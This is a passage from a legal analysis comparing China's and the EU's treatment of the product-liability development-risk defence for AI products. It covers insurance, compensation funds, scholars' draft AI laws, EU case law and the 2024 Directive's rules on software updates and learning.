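Shifting a loss from the injured person to the producer can be worthwhile even if it prevents no accidents, because ten thousand buyers can each pay a little more for a robot far more easily than one injured owner can pay for a lifetime of care. In *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, Liu Ruishuang (2025) observes that no country's tort law can remedy every loss, so lawmakers have to decide which losses to shift, and argues that AI has upset the old balance between doctors' freedom and patients' protection. Spreading losses through prices is a good reason to make producers liable,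 provided they can pay for the losses or insure against them.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A maker can usually insure against harm more easily than a pedestrian, who does not know which cars will pass or what software they run. But insurance for AI makers is still scarce. Zhang Wei of the law firm Han Kun writes in *AI相关风险，能落入传统保险的保障范围吗？* (2026) that China has no mature, dedicated insurance for the new liabilities AI creates, only exploratory products. Some large international insurers now exclude losses caused by a company's use of AI. Zhang knew of no public case in which a Chinese insurer had refused a claim for that reason.

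The difficulty of insuring against unknown dangers weakens the case for removing the defence immediately. Insurers set premiums from past losses, and an undiscovered danger has no record of losses. A large carmaker could pay a few such claims itself, but a small robotics firm might go bankrupt, leaving its customers no better off than if the defence had succeeded. However, the defence leaves the risk with people who are even less able to insure against it properly, and insurers have little reason to develop cover for a liability that makers do not have.

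Some writers have proposed dedicated funds, usually as part of a plan to give AI legal personality. In *人工智能民事主体资格论*, Shi Guanbin (2019) suggests that an AI could pay for the harm it causes from compulsory insurance money, comparable to a company's registered capital, though Shi sees no urgent need for the change. Ning and Li reply that giving an AI property is pointless because it has no will of its own and cannot manage it. They are right about legal personality, but a fund does not require it, since a public body could hold the money and pay victims directly.

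In *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019), translated by Zheng, the American lawyer John Frank Weaver proposes insurance or a reserve fund for harm where no human was to blame and the product had no defect. Development-risk cases involve a defect, so the fund would have to be extended to cover them. Chinese traffic law offers a limited precedent. Under Article 1216 of the Civil Code, a public assistance fund advances rescue and funeral costs when a driver flees and nobody can identify the vehicle.

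A fund for undiscoverable defects would pay victims quickly and protect small makers from ruinous claims. But a flat levy of 100 yuan per car would weaken the incentive to improve safety, because a maker that searches hard for flaws would pay as much as one that does not search at all. The fund should therefore be able to recover its money from a maker that neglected known tests or failed to monitor its products after sale. With that power, it would be fairer than the present defence and still easier for the industry to afford than unlimited liability.

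### The scholars' drafts and the state of legislation

In March 2024 a group of Chinese scholars published a draft AI law, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. AGORA's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The draft's liability chapter has no development-risk defence of its own. It gives a victim three possible claims against a provider, but a provider that could not have known of the flaw can avoid liability under each.

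| Claim under the scholars' draft | Basis of liability | Provider's answer to an undiscoverable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI (Article 85) | The provider failed to meet its duties under the AI law | It met those duties |
| Critical AI (Article 85) | The law presumes that the provider was at fault | It proves that it was not at fault |
| Product liability, if the provider is also the producer or seller (Article 88) | The product was defective | As producer, it proves development risk under the Product Quality Law |

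Critical AI includes systems with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, as well as foundation models (large general-purpose models) above a certain size. Product liability would usually be the best of the three claims for a victim who can prove a defect, because a provider can more easily show that it took proper care than that no available method could have revealed the flaw.

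The draft creates something close to a follow-up observation duty. Developers and providers must regularly check for vulnerabilities, and those responsible for critical AI must assess its risks at least once a year and disclose any they find. A provider that neglects these duties may have to pay for the resulting harm, but the draft does not make the development-risk defence depend on fulfilling them. Its "compliance exemption" reduces only administrative and criminal penalties, so a good compliance system would not cancel a victim's claim for compensation. The draft also excludes free and open-source AI, which is closer to Wu's position than to Zheng's.

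The draft lets a victim claim directly from the insurer of an AI provider or user, and the wrongdoer must make up any shortfall. It does not require anyone to take out insurance. It also leaves open whether the insurer must pay when the insured company has a complete defence. An insurer that covers only legal liability would argue that it owes nothing in that case.

Other academic groups have written their own versions. A Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project produced DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) and later a second version. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a 2024 symposium, noted that scholars still disagreed about the aims, structure and specific rules of an AI law. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reports that a later academic proposal recommends clearer fair-use rules for training open-source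 models and more protection for generative AI services against infringement claims. Neither change concerns undiscoverable product defects.

China still had no dedicated national AI law in November 2026, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had said in July that it would speed up work on one. Zheng wanted lawmakers to start work on the AI law and the revision of the Product Quality Law together, so that the rules on safety and liability would be consistent. With the revision stalled, the AI law may well come first. It could change the defence for AI products even without the revision, because special provisions in Chinese statutes prevail over general ones.

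Cities and provinces are passing or drafting their own AI regulations, which the state magazine Outlook describes in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) as a useful trial for later safety rules. Local governments may test monitoring duties or insurance schemes, but they cannot remove the Article 41 defence, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for national statutes.

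## How does the EU treat the same defence?

China modelled its development-risk defence on Article 7(e) of *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985), hereafter the 1985 Directive. A directive requires member states to bring their own laws into line with it, so an injured person sues under national law. The EU has now replaced the 1985 Directive. If the maker can still update a product, the new version also takes account of scientific knowledge gained after the sale.

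The original defence was a compromise. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces it to thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. A 1976 draft of the Directive would have made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament proposed exempting them in 1979, and member states disagreed. The final text included the defence, but Article 15 let each state drop it. The Council also had to decide after ten years whether to repeal the defence, which remained in force.

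### Whose knowledge counts

Article 41 leaves some doubt about whose knowledge counts. The European Court of Justice settled most of this question for the 1985 Directive in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law excused a producer if makers of similar products could not be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a firm that took its industry's usual precautions would escape liability.

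The Court dismissed the case. The British statute told judges to follow the Directive, and the Commission could not point to any judge who had done otherwise. But the Court also explained what a producer has to prove under Article 7(e):

- The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that exists, whatever the practice in the producer's industry.
- The law presumes that the producer has this knowledge, so its own ignorance is no excuse.
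- The knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in a local Chinese-language journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European producer to know of the finding. But a single dissenting opinion could be enough to make a danger foreseeable. The Manchurian example is less convincing now because, as Izquierdo Grau notes, machine translation makes it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research.

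Secret research is a more important problem for AI, since few outsiders can study the products. *A mesterséges intelligencia által a szakadék szélére sodort mentesülési lehetőség* (Erdélyi, 2023), an article by a Hungarian law student, concludes that a producer can use the defence even if it privately knows of the danger. That reading would reward secrecy, and the Court's test doesn't require it. The test ignores what a producer actually knew so that the producer cannot plead ignorance. A finding in the producer's own files was still accessible to it. A rival's secret test results are different, because the producer had no way of seeing them.

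### Known dangers in unknown items

The English High Court applied the defence in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but when most of the claimants received it, nobody could have avoided the risk, because scientists at first had not identified the virus and later had no test for it.

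In *A vs National Blood Authority* (2001), the two sides disagreed about what "the defect" meant. The blood authorities said the defence should apply if no accessible information could have revealed the infection in the particular donation. The claimants replied that a producer who knows that some of its products are dangerous supplies them at its own risk. Mr Justice Burton agreed with the claimants. He held that the defence was unavailable once the general danger was known, even though nobody could tell which donations were infected.

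Burton also considered the outcome under the authorities' reading, and found that the infection was discoverable in individual donations from 1 March 1990. People infected in the two years before that date could therefore have lost their claims.

Courts elsewhere have disagreed on this point. Erdélyi describes a German case in which a mineral water bottle with hairline cracks exploded and injured a nine-year-old girl's eye. Germany's highest civil court held in 1995 that the danger of such cracks was well known, so it did not matter that they were unavoidable in that bottle. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court rejected a claim over HIV-infected blood. It accepted that the blood was defective but allowed the defence under the Dutch version of Article 7(e). The blood supplier put the risk of infection at one in a million, and a test at the time could not have detected the virus.

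None of these decisions binds a Chinese court, but under the English and German reasoning, the producer of the one battery in a million that catches fire is clearly liable because it knows the general danger. Likewise, a carmaker that knows its type of vision model sometimes misses stationary vehicles at dusk could not escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted which vehicle it would miss. The danger would count as known even if engineers did not understand its cause, just as doctors knew about the infections before anyone had identified the virus.

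The reasoning must have a limit, or the general knowledge that software contains mistakes would always defeat the defence. Burton left the defence open for an occasional faulty product whose underlying problem was still unknown. In the blood case the known problem was a particular kind of infection, and the closest equivalent in AI is a recognised type of failure. If nobody had recognised the flaw in the car example before the November 2027 paper, the English decision would not defeat the defence.

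### The new Directive and software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (the 2024 Directive) covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The original wording left out products launched on 9 December itself, but a correction published in May 2026 included them. The 1985 Directive still applies to products launched before 9 December 2026. Since claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, courts could hear new cases under the 1985 version of the defence until late 2036.

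Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. The recitals (explanations printed before the articles) specify that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer. AI therefore does not need a physical carrier to be a product rather than a service, as it does in China. Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

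The user in the Hangzhou chatbot case would probably have lost in the EU as well, because the 2024 Directive does not impose liability for purely economic loss. It is less clear whether the Directive covers physical injury caused by a chatbot's advice. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, gives the example of a user with a fever who asks a chatbot on their phone for medical advice, and points out that the phone's manufacturer would not be liable and that recital 13 does not treat information as a product. But the more obvious defendant is the chatbot's developer, and the same recital covers software supplied as a service. A court would have to decide whether the information or the software caused the injury. The software is the more convincing answer when it composed the advice for that particular user, since an e-book cannot do that.

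A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the 2024 Directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Under recital 48, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. These rules may lead more producers to use the development-risk defence, as may Ning and Li's proposal in China.

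### Knowledge after the sale

Under the new version of the defence, in Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 Directive, the manufacturer must prove that the objective state of knowledge could not reveal the defect when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A product is within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

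Suppose the woman in the car example had bought her car in the EU in March 2027. The maker could still update the car, as it did in January 2028, so the court would consider the scientific knowledge available up to the crash in June 2028. The paper was public by then, so the defence would fail. She could recover from the maker without proving that its response was late or inadequate, which she would probably have to prove in China.

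The two systems differ most when the maker responds to the paper promptly and carefully. The Chinese owner would then probably recover nothing, while the European owner would still win, because the maker's care is irrelevant and, under recital 31, a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. However, the court could reduce or refuse the European owner's compensation if she had carelessly ignored a warning.

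If the crash had happened in October 2027, the month before the paper appeared, the European maker could use the defence too, as long as the court accepted the narrow description of the defect. The EU rule therefore protects people injured after somebody has discovered the danger, but the earliest victims, whose accidents may lead researchers to discover it, still bear their own losses.

The word "or" in Article 11(1)(e) probably does not let the maker choose the earlier date. If it did, adding the period of control would achieve nothing, because the maker could always choose the day of the sale. Recital 52 supports this stricter reading, since it mentions only the period of control. The recitals also describe the launch as the moment when a product normally leaves the maker's control, so the launch date makes most sense for products like the coated pan, which the maker cannot change afterwards.

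The end of the period is less clear. Read literally, the text extends the period past the accident for as long as the maker can update the car, so a paper published in 2030 could defeat the defence for a crash in 2028. Although the text does not set such a limit, a court would probably stop at the date of the injury, because later knowledge could not have made any difference to the victim.

The rule also avoids giving manufacturers a reason to stop updating, which could happen in China if every update counted as a new circulation. The EU rule applies if a manufacturer is able to update the product, whether or not it does. A toymaker could still sell toys that nobody can update, but then it could not repair them remotely if a danger emerged.

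### Updates and learned behaviour

The later-defect defence survives in Article 11(1)(c), and the maker only has to show that the defect probably did not exist at the launch. Article 11(2) withdraws this defence if the defect comes from one of four things within the manufacturer's control:

- a connected digital service that the product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
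- software, including updates and upgrades
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product.

If the January 2028 update had itself introduced the flaw, the carmaker could not escape liability by arguing that the car was sound when it left the factory. The same applies to the home-care robot that learns to lift its owner too quickly, because under recital 50 a maker also remains responsible for machine-learning algorithms. A maker is not responsible for the lack of an update that it supplied but the owner did not install.

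Article 11(2) does not affect the development-risk defence, so the robot's maker can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect while the robot was within the maker's control. Recital 32 makes this difficult because it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The recital concerns how a court decides whether a product is defective, so it does not abolish the defence for products that learn. But it supports treating the maker's failure to limit the robot's learning as the defect, and that failure is much easier to discover in advance than the particular movement that injured the owner.

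Under recital 40, a product also counts as newly placed on the market at the moment an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also affect the danger the product poses. A new map would not qualify, but a new driving system might, and a new ten-year period for claims would then begin.

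### The dispute over AI

Many European writers doubt that the defence suits AI. Izquierdo Grau reports that most authors who have considered the question would deny the defence to producers who blame an unpredictable algorithm, and cites the Commission's 2019 expert group on liability and new technologies for this view. The argument is that producers know products that learn may behave unpredictably, so they should accept that risk when they sell them.

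Izquierdo Grau adds that the unpredictability is limited. A self-driving car chooses its manoeuvres using data from its own journeys and from the rest of the fleet, and the producer can study that data. To deal with hacking, producers can consult a European database of known vulnerabilities and send out fixes. The 2024 article concludes that the defence should in practice remain limited to medicines and food.

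These arguments are weaker for a type of failure that nobody has recognised, because fleet data helps only if somebody knows what to look for or the failure has already happened often enough to stand out. Article 11(1)(e) of the final Directive expressly allows the defence while the producer controls the product, if the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period. Izquierdo Grau also suggests that a producer cannot use the defence at all during that period, but relies on a recital in the draft Directive about defects that arise after the sale.

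In the 2026 article, Izquierdo Grau would apply the Directive's rule on continuous learning only to "generative" AI, meaning systems that keep learning from their surroundings. The label is confusing because a system's ability to generate text is separate from its ability to learn after release. Izquierdo Grau's doubts about the ten-year limit are more useful. A product that changes every month may become dangerous in its eleventh year because of something it learned in its tenth, and the claim would already have expired unless the change was a substantial modification. Izquierdo Grau accepts that ten years may be enough in practice because technology becomes obsolete so quickly, but this reason applies more to phones than to cars.

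According to Izquierdo Grau, most of the consumer and business organisations that responded to the Commission's consultation opposed deleting the defence, while legal scholars were more divided. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, writing in 2020, expected the defence to play a key role for automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms, although a maker would find it very hard to prove. Erdélyi argues that makers should not be liable for errors that result purely from self-learning and have no source in the product's manufacture, design or instructions. However, a product's ability to learn is itself part of its design, so it is difficult to treat such errors as having no source there.

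Erdélyi also repeats Chatzipanagiotis's warning that strict liability for updates could discourage makers from releasing them. The warning has less force against the 2024 Directive, because a maker can also be liable when a car becomes unsafe for lack of an update.

The recitals justify both the defence and liability without fault as a fair division of risk. Neither that principle nor the text explains why a person injured before the danger was discoverable should bear a loss that the maker would bear if the injury happened afterwards. The best explanation is that once the danger is discoverable, a maker can look for it, estimate the cost and decide whether to keep the product in use.

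### National exclusions

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have kept the defence and prevented member states from excluding it. In the Council, the governments restored the option to exclude it. Under Article 18 of the 2024 Directive, a state may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may also introduce a new exclusion, but only if the measure is limited to specific categories of products, serves the public interest and is proportionate. The state must then wait up to six months while the Commission considers whether to issue a non-binding opinion.

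According to Erdélyi, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the 1985 Directive, while Spain excluded it for medicines and food, France for products derived from the human body, such as blood, and Germany for medicines. If Finland keeps its general exclusion and applies it to cars with AI, a person injured there in October 2027 could recover even though nobody had yet discovered the flaw. A state that wanted a new exclusion for self-driving cars would have a good case, because cars are a specific category and can kill bystanders who never agreed to the risk. An exclusion for "all AI" would be harder to justify because it would also cover harmless products.

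States have less freedom to add their own conditions. When France first implemented the 1985 Directive, it allowed the defence only to producers that had monitored their products after sale. The European Court of Justice held that France could not change the conditions of the defence. France's condition was close to the stricter version of Zheng's proposal for China. China's legislature could adopt such a rule, while an EU state would have to use the exclusion procedure.

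The 1985 Directive let states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The 2024 Directive forbids such caps but allows compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for people who recover nothing because no one is liable. A state could therefore keep the defence and set up an industry fund for the victims of undiscoverable defects.

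### China and the EU compared

| | China | EU under the 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products made for sale, including AI with a physical carrier; courts have so far treated chatbots as services | Physical products and software, including AI in the cloud; excludes non-commercial open-source software |
| Date of knowledge | When the item was put into circulation | From the launch for as long as the maker can update the product |
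| Updates | Unclear whether an update sets a new date; the maker must respond to defects discovered after sale | The maker cannot use the later-defect defence for software under its control; a substantial modification counts as a new launch |
| Burden of proof | The claimant proves defect, loss and causation, though courts often relax this for consumers; the producer proves the defence | The claimant proves the same things, with help from disclosure and presumptions; the maker proves the defence |
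| Power to exclude the defence | The national legislature can do so by statute | States may keep existing exclusions if they notify them in time, and add new ones for specific products |
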